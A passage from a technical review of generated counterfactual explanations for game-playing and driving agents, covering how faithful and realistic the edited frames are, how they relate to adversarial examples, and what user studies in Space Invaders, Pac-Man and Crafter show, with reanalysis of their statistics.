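The appendix also describes ten variants of the network with different inputs. One variant received the scene description and the vector from the Wasserstein autoencoder, but no action probabilities. It produced high-quality frames, but its edits typically changed nothing. Another variant, which received only the policy's internal vector, redrew recorded frames accurately but produced quite unrealistic edits, so accurate copying of real frames is a poor guide to the quality of edits. In a variant without the Wasserstein autoencoder, Olson and colleagues set the target action's probability 1% above that of the original action and rescaled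 the probabilities to add up to one. Surprisingly, the pictures were as good as those of the full method and showed a small, meaningful change. This suggests that realism depends more on the encoder and discriminator than on the Wasserstein autoencoder, but the comparison rests on sample images without scores.

The full method's failures include the Seaquest frame with two submarines. Olson and colleagues explain that, given its inputs, the generator's best prediction was to put a submarine in both places. The expected squared error can be lower for such a compromise. Suppose the submarine is equally likely, given the inputs, to be on the left or the right, and its pixels have a brightness of 1 against a background of 0. If the generator draws one solid submarine, it is wrong half the time. The squared error is then 2 per submarine pixel, 1 for the missing pixel and 1 for the misplaced one,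 so the average is 1. Drawing both submarines at half brightness always gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The agent may still act differently if its submarine were elsewhere, as the frame suggests. But if the agent does change its action when given this frame, the cause could be the new submarine or how unusual it is to see two.

### Rating the frames

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people who were not experts in machine learning to rate the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). After playing the game for five minutes, each participant rated 30 frames in random order: ten from the game, ten from CSE and ten from the reduced version that uses only the policy's internal vector.

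Real frames scored 4.97 on average, and CSE's edits scored 4.00, far above the reduced version's 1.93. Participants were somewhat suspicious even of real frames, which averaged only "most parts real".

The difference between CSE's edits and real frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). Olson and colleagues reasonably conclude that the edits came close to looking like game frames but were not perfect. This result does not show that people could not tell them apart, because a test can fail to detect a difference that exists. To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers must choose a margin in advance and demonstrate that the plausible range for the difference falls inside it. If the margin were half a point, for example, the measured gap of 0.97 would already fall outside it.

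The p-value is also hard to reconcile with the averages. If the test compared each participant's average rating for real frames with their average for CSE's frames, a p-value of 0.458 would require roughly a third of participants to have rated the real frames about three points higher, and nearly everyone else to have rated them slightly lower. That is possible but odd. The paper reports only the three averages, so it would be worth rerunning the test on the individual ratings.

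The participants rated still frames, so they could not have noticed a bullet changing direction between frames. Even high ratings measure only how a frame looks to a person.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to make edits faithful is to put the policy into the generator's loss, as SAFE-RL does. But the edits may then contain hidden adversarial patterns, which raise validity whether or not the viewer's explanation is right.

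Samadi and colleagues' results for SAFE-RL hint at the trade-off. In the highway test of its two extra losses, adding the prediction loss raised validity but worsened FID, from 1.39 to 1.50 without the fuse loss and from 1.15 to 1.28 with it. In Pong, SAFE-RL had the highest validity and the worst FID of the three methods for two of the three agents, but it was best on both measures for the third. This is weak evidence, because the FID differences are small and the network used to compute FID was trained on photographs, though it fits the expectation that pressure to change the action reduces realism somewhat.

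One might test the edits for hidden adversarial patterns by running them on a second agent trained on the same game. But such patterns can carry over between models, and Freiesleben notes that those well past the decision boundary carry over best. The edit therefore gets only modest support if the second agent also changes its action, and if it doesn't, the two agents may just play differently.

SAFE-RL's saliency guidance is only as good as the saliency map, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) gives reasons for caution about such maps. Its survey of 90 papers found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

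They then tested some typical claims by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, people often say that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. One agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included, and expected the bright region to move with them. It became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. So the brightness depended on the tunnel's position, and the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

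In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency was weak and inconsistent over 1,000 frames, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient than distant ones. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, distance and saliency were almost uncorrelated (−0.06 to 0.04).

These experiments cast more doubt on the conclusions people draw from saliency maps than on the maps themselves. An agent that has learned to aim at a tunnel on only one side of the screen should produce a lopsided map. A person can treat a map as a hypothesis and test it, but SAFE-RL's generator trains on the map as if it were correct. If the map doesn't highlight a decisive bullet, the fuse loss penalises changing the bullet about as much as changing empty background. The generator then learns to change something else, and the viewer never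 sees that the bullet mattered.

Atrey and colleagues tested three kinds of saliency map but not Eigen-CAM, which SAFE-RL uses, so it is uncertain how much their results apply to it. A newer method such as VisionMask, whose maps depend on the action, unlike Eigen-CAM's, might give better guidance if it holds up in independent tests.

LeapFactual's optional last phase pushes an edit past the classifier's boundary towards typical members of the target class, giving up some faithfulness to the classifier for realism. Cao and colleagues call edits that stop at the boundary uninformative and potentially misleading, because an 8 that the classifier now labels a 6 may lack the features of a real 6.

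The extra phase makes sense for producing training images. For explaining the classifier, the half-finished 6 is arguably more useful because it shows how little the classifier needs. Similarly, if a driving model treats an amber light as green, an edit that goes on to draw a perfect green light would hide that.

### Is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

The search formula of Wachter and colleagues does not distinguish between erasing a ghost and adding invisible noise. As Freiesleben notes, solving it can produce either a counterfactual or an adversarial example, and researchers disagree about whether the two differ at all.

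Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what they mean to people. In their view, an unsuitable distance measure makes a counterfactual less relevant, but it is still a counterfactual. They also reject the suggestion that adversarial examples describe impossible situations, since attackers have used them in the real world. An explanation such as "the ghost is gone" means something to people because it uses a concept they have, unlike a list of changed pixel values. They infer that good explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

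Freiesleben disagrees, using the thought experiment of a digit classifier that is always right. Starting from a 3, one can still search for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to another class, and might find a similar-looking 9. That image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake. The two concepts therefore differ, since only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. One of his adversarial examples is a handwritten 0 surrounded by scattered dots, which a network classifies as a 5.

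A smaller difference, he adds, is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original to serve its purpose, whereas a counterfactual has to be the closest input that changes the output. Otherwise, irrelevant changes get into the explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and an edit that reverses the decision changes both her income and her gender. If changing her income alone would have been enough, her gender looks like a cause even though it had no influence.

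By this standard, hardly any edit from a generator is a true counterfactual, because the generator redraws the whole frame and adds correlated changes such as the brighter pill. Such an edit shows that the new picture as a whole is sufficient for the new action, but not that every change was necessary. Freiesleben grants that an input slightly farther from the original than necessary can still be a relevant explanation, which seems right as long as the viewer knows about the unnecessary changes.

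*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. It also derives upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be, and checks those limits on several real data sets. Defining the two concepts differently therefore does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find one and avoid the other.

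The misclassification criterion also does not carry over well to policies, because a Pac-Man frame, unlike an image of the digit 3, has no correct label.

Atrey and colleagues' classification of changes to a game offers a substitute. Some changes affect the pixels but not the state of the game, and their example is adversarial noise. Others alter the state and therefore the pixels too. One could call an edit to a policy's input adversarial if it changes the action but not the state of the game. This doesn't require deciding which action is right. A person can often judge by eye whether the state has changed, and in a simulator the two states can be compared directly. Borderline cases remain, such as a bullet that moves by one pixel.

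### Checking an edit against the policy

No single test establishes that an edit is faithful, but several tests together can rule out most of the ways it could mislead. It is best to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and work up.

The first test to run is the validity test, which feeds the edited state back to the policy and uses the unedited state, in the same format, as a control. It rules out edits that have no effect on the policy, but noise passes it easily, and so does a generator that produces the same scene for every query.

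Next, apply the parts of the edit one at a time. The difference between the original and the edited frame usually falls into a few separate regions, plus a faint residue spread over the whole picture. One can copy any combination of these regions into the original frame and run the policy on the result. Here is an invented example for a frame in which the agent goes left and the target action is "right":

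| Parts copied into the original frame | Action |
|---|---|
| None | left |
| Ghost erased | left |
| Pill added | left |
| Faint residue | left |
| Ghost erased and pill added | left |
| Pill added and faint residue | left |
| Ghost erased and faint residue | right |
| All three | right |

The full edit changes the policy's action, and a viewer would attribute this to the missing ghost. But erasing the ghost is not enough without a residue that viewers can't see, so the visible explanation is at best partial. The pill has no effect on the action and should not appear in the picture.

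Testing every combination of three parts takes eight runs, and ten parts take 1,024, which a small game-playing network can handle in seconds. A moved object changes the frame in two places, and these have to be copied together, because copying only one would make the object appear twice or not at all.

Even if an edit passes this test, its effect may come partly from the way the generator draws. Making the same change in the game or simulator and rendering the frames there removes the generator's small drawing errors and keeps all the frames in the stack consistent with one another. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.

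Their experiment with the score in Amidar shows how much this can add. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character, which is surprising because it has no effect on the game. They reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, kept it fixed for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and let it fall. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, typically because it died early, so the agent did depend on the display. Yet the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same each time, and the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency was at most 0.27. The saliency maps showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's behavior.

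In such experiments, Atrey and colleagues warn against what the literature on causation calls "fat-hand" interventions, which alter more than the researcher intended. Moving Pac-Man to another corridor, for example, also changes his distance from every ghost and pill. They also advise against intervening repeatedly on agents with a memory, because the agent's earlier experience of the game then affects the result. Where no simulator exists, researchers can sometimes edit the pixels by hand, though this is more tedious.

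The remaining tests evaluate the method rather than individual edits. One replaces the policy with a randomised copy, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps. If a generative method produces much the same edits for the trained and randomised policies, the edits must come from the generator and its training frames.

How to run the test depends on the method. A search such as STEEX only needs the random network put into its formula. GANterfactual-RL learns from labelled frames, so the test requires relabelling the recorded frames with the random network's actions and retraining the generator. A random network may choose the same action for nearly every frame, leaving few or no examples of the others. In that case it is easier to shuffle the original action labels among the frames. The labels then have no connection with the pictures, so a generator trained on them should learn to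 leave most of the frame unchanged. If it still removes ghosts when asked for "right", the removal of ghosts in the real agent's explanations is suspect.

The most convincing test is to plant a flaw in a policy and see whether the edits reveal it, because this is one of the few cases where the right answer is known. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent with the part of the screen containing its own ship masked out. Finding a suitable flaw took several attempts. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which made the flaw obvious. Hiding the barriers made no difference, since the agent learned where they were, and an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. They failed to train a competent agent that could not see the enemies. The agent that could not see its ship took 160 million game steps to roughly match the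 normal agent's score, and people could not identify it by watching it play.

In all of the CSE edits that Olson and colleagues produced for this agent, the ship stays where it is, whereas edits for the normal agent do move it. GANterfactual-RL gave the same result in the examples that Huber and colleagues show. This is notable because the ship's position follows from the agent's earlier moves, so it could easily have been correlated with the current action, and a generator could have moved the ship for that reason alone. The higher *λ* for this agent also encouraged larger changes, which makes the result more notable.

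For comparison, Olson and colleagues also showed people the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. These frames are perfectly realistic because they come from the game. But the ship is often in a different position in them, which misleadingly suggests that its position matters to the agent, even though the agent cannot see the ship.

The test has a clear limit, though, because CSE passed it even though only 17% of its edits for this agent produced the target action. Huber and colleagues think CSE passed because it is good at leaving alone whatever is unrelated to the action. The changes in any one edit may still have little to do with the agent's choice.

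A blind spot can only test whether a method adds changes that the policy ignores. Testing whether the method finds what the policy does use requires planting a cue, as in OCTET, which trained a driving model to react to cars on the wrong side. The hardest cue for a generator would be a faint texture that appears in the training frames whenever one action is rewarded. An agent would probably learn to use this texture, and a method that then explained the agent's choices with ghosts and pills would be wrong about the cause, even if its pictures were realistic.

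## Whether the edits help people understand an agent

An edit can pass every check against the policy without helping a viewer understand the agent, so some researchers have tested edits on people. They first have to choose which moments of a game to explain, which alternative action to ask about, and how to show the difference. These choices can change the test's result even with the same generator.

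### Choosing the moment and the alternative action

In their study of Space Invaders agents, Olson and colleagues chose query states by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. They do not say whether they looked for high or low entropy, but they took the idea from Huang and colleagues (2018), who look for critical states where one action is clearly better than the rest. This implies low entropy. With six actions, a policy that gives one action 95% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.28, against a maximum of 1.79. Olson and colleagues also kept the chosen frames at least ten time steps apart. One of their agents had very low entropy at the start of the game, so without the gap many of its frames could have come from the opening moments.

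Huber and colleagues selected game states from their Pac-Man agents' play with HIGHLIGHTS-Div, an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018). It rates a state as important if the agent's estimates of future reward differ greatly between its best and worst actions, and it avoids picking several states that look alike. Each agent played 50 games, from which the algorithm picked five states.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost behind her, and the agent values going left at 100, going up at 99 and turning back at 0. The gap of 100 between the best and worst actions makes this an important state. But if the agent chooses left and up with equal probability, its entropy is 0.69, so the entropy rule might not select the state. The target action then matters a great deal, because changing "left" to "up" would only switch between two nearly equal actions, whereas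 making the agent turn back would probably require removing the ghost.

For CSE, Olson and colleagues chose the target action that moved the search furthest in the Wasserstein autoencoder's latent space, leaving out "do nothing". The closest alternative often changed the picture very little or not at all. Viewers therefore saw the largest of these edits, even though each is meant to be the smallest one for its target action. Huber and colleagues instead chose target actions that change the character's direction, picking a new direction at random at junctions. They showed only one edit per state because they worried that more would overload people.

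Both procedures prevent researchers from hand-picking their best-looking examples, but viewers can't ask their own questions, such as why the agent did not shoot. Olson and colleagues considered letting people explore freely but decided against it because many target actions leave the frame unchanged.

### Showing the difference

Atari frames are small, and an edit may be only a few pixels wide. Olson and colleagues therefore placed a third picture between the original and edited frames, showing the original with the changes highlighted in blue. They made the highlights by taking the absolute difference between the two frames, blurring it and adding it to the original. Clicking on the original frame played the last four frames as a short animation.

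An absolute difference doesn't show the direction of a change, so an alien becomes a blue patch whether it appears or disappears. A viewer has to compare the outer pictures to tell which happened. The highlights also work badly in Crazy Climber, where the climber stays at a fixed height on the screen while the building scrolls past.

Huber and colleagues put a slider under each frame instead. Moving it from left to right blends the original into the edit pixel by pixel, so a ghost that the edit erases gradually fades. This draws attention to the change without a separate picture. But the positions in between show frames that cannot occur in the game, and the actions written above the picture apply only to the original and the fully edited frame.

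Neither study showed the same edits in two different displays. Olson and colleagues did ask people after every example which picture they had used. With CSE's edits, the most common answer was "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 answers), and few people relied on one picture alone.

### Finding the flawed agent

Olson and colleagues tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use the edits to identify a faulty agent before deployment. Participants had to choose between the normal Space Invaders agent and the one that cannot see its own ship. Of the 60 participants, roughly half were undergraduates. Thirty were shown CSE's edits and the other 30 were shown real frames.

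Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing one full game. They then said which agent had faulty sensors, or that they could not tell, and guessed whether the faulty agent was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The tutorial that followed avoided the word "counterfactual" because it had confused people in trials. Instead, it used the example of a self-driving car that would go straight instead of turning right if a fallen tree blocked the side road.

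In the main part, each person studied 20 explanations in random order, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their own total ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

The real frames were the most similar recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently. The researchers found them by comparing the policy's internal vectors across 25 million steps of play.

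| | CSE, before | CSE, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Random guessing would get both the agent and the object right one time in eight, or for about four people in 30. Five people in the real-frames group got both right, barely more than chance, while 18 of the 30 who saw CSE's edits did, far more than chance would predict.

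The real frames did worse because the closest recorded state was often not very similar to the original. Some had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, some had many more or fewer enemies, and some came from after the game had restarted. Nearly everything was then highlighted, so it was hard to pick out a cause. The ship had also moved in many of them, and anyone who ticked "ship" for that reason ended up with a chart in which the blind agent appeared to be watching it. In CSE's edits the ship stays still, so the lack of ticks for "ship" was a clue to the flaw.

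The task suits CSE particularly well, because people only had to notice which object never changed, and they could do that even if an edit didn't change the agent's action. The treatment also included the chart, which one participant in the CSE group said had influenced their decision most, so the study does not show how people would have done with the pictures alone.

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not show whether the explanations helped them. All 60 said the explanations were useful, including the group whose correct answers fell from 19 to 14.

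### What the reported p-values compare

Olson and colleagues report that both groups became significantly better at identifying the flawed agent, with p = 0.0011 for CSE and p = 0.0009 for real frames. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the explanations had made no difference. The value for real frames is strange because fewer people in that group were right afterwards. Olson and colleagues later give p = 0.1432 for the change in the real-frames group and p = 10⁻⁹ for the improvement with CSE, without explaining why these values differ from the earlier ones.

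The first pair can be reconstructed from the published counts. The calculation below is not in the paper. It takes the three counts from before the explanations as the expected values and applies Pearson's chi-square test to the counts afterwards. For real frames, in the order of the table, this gives

$$\frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} = 1.3 + 0 + 12.5 = 13.8$$

With three categories, the p-value is just under 0.0010, or 0.0009 when truncated to four decimal places. The same calculation for CSE gives 13.6 and p = 0.0011, so Olson and colleagues very probably ran this test. It detects any change in the answers, for better or worse. The five additional people who could not tell account for 12.5 of the total of 13.8 for real frames, so the "significant improvement" is mostly a sign that people had become less sure.

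The test also treats the earlier answers as exact expectations, although they came from 30 people and would vary in another sample. Because the same people answered twice, a better test would count only those who switched between a correct answer and any other. The paper does not publish individual answers, but its totals limit how many people could have switched. With CSE, only three people were not correct at the end, so at most three abandoned a correct answer. If all three did, 13 others switched to one, and even in this least favourable case the p-value is about 0.02. With real frames, the strongest case for harm is that five people abandoned a correct answer and nobody gained one, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

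The improvement with CSE holds regardless of how the individual answers were distributed, but the decline with real frames could be chance. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", but a sample of 30 people is too small to establish this. There is good evidence that CSE's edits worked better than the real frames, since a chi-square test comparing 27 correct answers with 14 gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Part of this difference may come from the different rules for choosing the target action.

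### Recognising an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues set a harder task, in which no object stays still. One of their three Pac-Man agents concentrated on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on ordinary ghosts. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five chosen states for an agent and the action it took in each. One group saw only these. A second group could also use a slider to see an edit made by CSE, and a third could do the same with an edit made by GANterfactual-RL.

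People then selected, from a list of six, up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned a point for choosing the right object and no wrong one. Selecting Pac-Man did not affect the score, since every agent needs to know where its character is. Someone who selected Pac-Man and one other object at random would be right one time in five, for an average total of 0.6 points across the three agents.

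| | No edits | CSE | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 | 3.20 | not stated |

The group without edits did little better than that guesser. The group shown GANterfactual-RL's edits scored roughly twice as high as the group without edits (p = 0.001) and also beat the group shown CSE's edits, though less clearly (p = 0.038). Huber and colleagues had predicted that CSE's edits would lead to lower scores than no edits, because so few of them change the agent's action. The CSE group instead scored higher than the group without edits, but they tested only for a lower score, so the test cannot confirm that CSE helped.

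Huber and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of saliency maps, where people reached 37% of the maximum score on a similar task. They report their own result as 50%, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants.

The last column has only 23 people, which is a problem because a power analysis had shown that each group needed 28. Each group began with 30. Huber and colleagues excluded people who gave nonsensical written answers, finished much too fast, or never looked at an edit. The control group had no edits to look at, so the last rule removed inattentive people from the other two groups but left them in the control group, which lost no one. The GANterfactual-RL group also had the most positive attitude to AI.

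If the seven people excluded from the GANterfactual-RL group had scored 0.80, like the control group, the GANterfactual-RL average would fall to 1.45. If all seven had scored zero, it would be about 1.3, still well above the control group. The lead over CSE is less secure. If CSE's two excluded people had also scored 0.80, that lead would shrink from 0.47 to 0.30 points and might no longer be statistically significant, since the reported p-value was already 0.038.

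Understanding the agents did not help people choose between them. Huber and colleagues showed participants pairs of agents and asked which one should play for them if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. No difference between the groups was significant, and the GANterfactual-RL group did, if anything, slightly worse than the others.

The agents' scores suggest why. The agent that feared ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps per game and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent lasted about 708 steps but scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume a longer game brings more points. Someone who had correctly learned from the edits that an agent avoids ghosts could therefore wrongly choose it for scoring points. An edit can show that a ghost made the agent turn round, but not how many points this behaviour earns over a whole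 game.

People were also less satisfied with CSE's edits than the control group was with plain frames (p = 0.004). For GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues report only that satisfaction was not higher than in the control group, with p = 0.996 in a test for higher satisfaction. A p-value so close to 1 means the difference was strongly in the other direction, so the GANterfactual-RL group was very probably less satisfied too, although it had learned the most. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. Ranking the three conditions by satisfaction would have almost reversed their order by how much people learned.

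### Generating the state before the expected action

Madhuri Singh and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested the reverse model from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* on people. It works together with the agent's ordinary, forward world model:

$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Suppose an agent walks past the stove when the user expected it to stop and cook. The forward model predicts the state that cooking would have led to. The reverse model takes this state and the action "cook" and generates an image of the state that should have come before. The difference between this image and the actual one is the explanation. To train the reverse model, the researchers take the agent's recorded experience, remove the rewards, reverse the order of the frames, and pair each frame with the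 action that led to it.

In principle, the actual state is also a correct answer, because the forward model started from it. The reverse model probably generates a different scene because it learned which scenes came before each action during training. The image therefore depends on how varied that training was.

The study used a kitchen in Crafter where an agent had to make coffee from ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained the agents in kitchens that never changed, so that the agents would fail when something changed. They then removed, moved or obstructed an object and recorded what happened. Seventy people recruited online watched these recordings and saw four snapshots from each. Of these participants, 37 also saw a generated image with every snapshot. Each participant identified the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what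 had happened to it, so a random answer would be right one time in 16.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Inessential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant for every change, and the images did not slow people down, who took 3.55 minutes per case with them and 3.68 without. People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. The satisfaction result is the reverse of the one for Pac-Man, perhaps because a generated kitchen shows the answer directly, while people have to interpret a Pac-Man edit.

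However, the fixed kitchens make the task easier than it would be elsewhere. If an agent has only been in one kitchen, its reverse model mostly generates that kitchen, so participants could find the cause by comparing the generated kitchen with the real one. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. If an agent were trained in thousands of kitchens, its reverse model would have no single layout to reproduce.

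The trust result is also not clearly a good sign. The survey measured trust in the tool, and the agent failed or wasted effort in every scenario. Explaining a failure should perhaps make people trust the explanation, but not the agent. The study did not test whether people would rely on the agent in the right situations.

### Studies with less encouraging results

Other work suggests that results depend on the task. *ACTER* (2024) explains failures through counterfactual sequences of actions, which show what the agent could have done earlier to avoid them. In its user study, participants tried to diagnose and correct failures that led to car crashes in a highway simulation. The explanations did not help non-experts do either. This is only indirect evidence against edited images, because *ACTER* changes the agent's actions rather than the image, but the task is close to what a user of a driving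 system would want to do.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) finds mixed support for counterfactuals as explanations of predictions from tabular data, the focus of most user studies. In one comparison of four kinds of explanation, counterfactuals had the greatest effect on people's answers, but in another they did no better than the alternatives. In a study of an advice app, people followed the advice even when it was wrong, so a large effect on people's answers is not always desirable.

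The more recent driving paper *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* used human evaluation to choose the most reliable way of removing an object from a driving scene. This helps ensure that the edited scenes are usable, but it does not measure what people learn about the driving model from them.

### What the studies leave untested

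The three studies of agents used simple game graphics. The closest test with camera images, the OCTET study, used a classifier with a yes-or-no output. Zemni and colleagues drew five different sets of photographs so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice. A driver's view can change in far more ways than a Space Invaders frame, and a planned path is harder to predict than a yes-or-no output such as "can turn right". In a street photograph, viewers may also overlook a real change among the small errors the generator makes throughout the image.

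The studies also lack expert users. OCTET's volunteers knew some deep learning, but they had not built the model they were examining. An engineer debugging a driving policy can rerun it, look at its training data and make edits by hand, so a useful study would compare what that engineer finds with a generator and without one in the same amount of time. Experts may need the generated edits less, or they may benefit more because they can test every suspicion an edit raises.

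The participants in the Space Invaders study also knew that one of the two agents had a fault. Someone testing a new agent does not know whether it has one, and may see a fault in any agent if the edits are strange enough. Showing some participants two normal agents would measure how often the edits cause false alarms.

The largest gap concerns edits that do not produce the intended action. The tutorial for CSE told people that the edited frame shows the smallest change that would make the agent act differently, which is false for most of CSE's edits. GANterfactual-RL's edits for the Pac-Man agents failed about half the time, and Huber and colleagues do not mention removing failed edits before their study. Many participants therefore probably read "the agent would go right" above a frame in which it would not. They still learned which object mattered, possibly because failed edits changed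 the right object by the wrong amount.

A study could separate the two effects by showing one group only edits that pass the validity test and another only edits that fail it, with the same labels. Both groups would predict the agent's action in new frames and say how sure they were. If the group shown failed edits was just as confident but more often wrong, viewers would need to know which edits had passed before relying on any of them.
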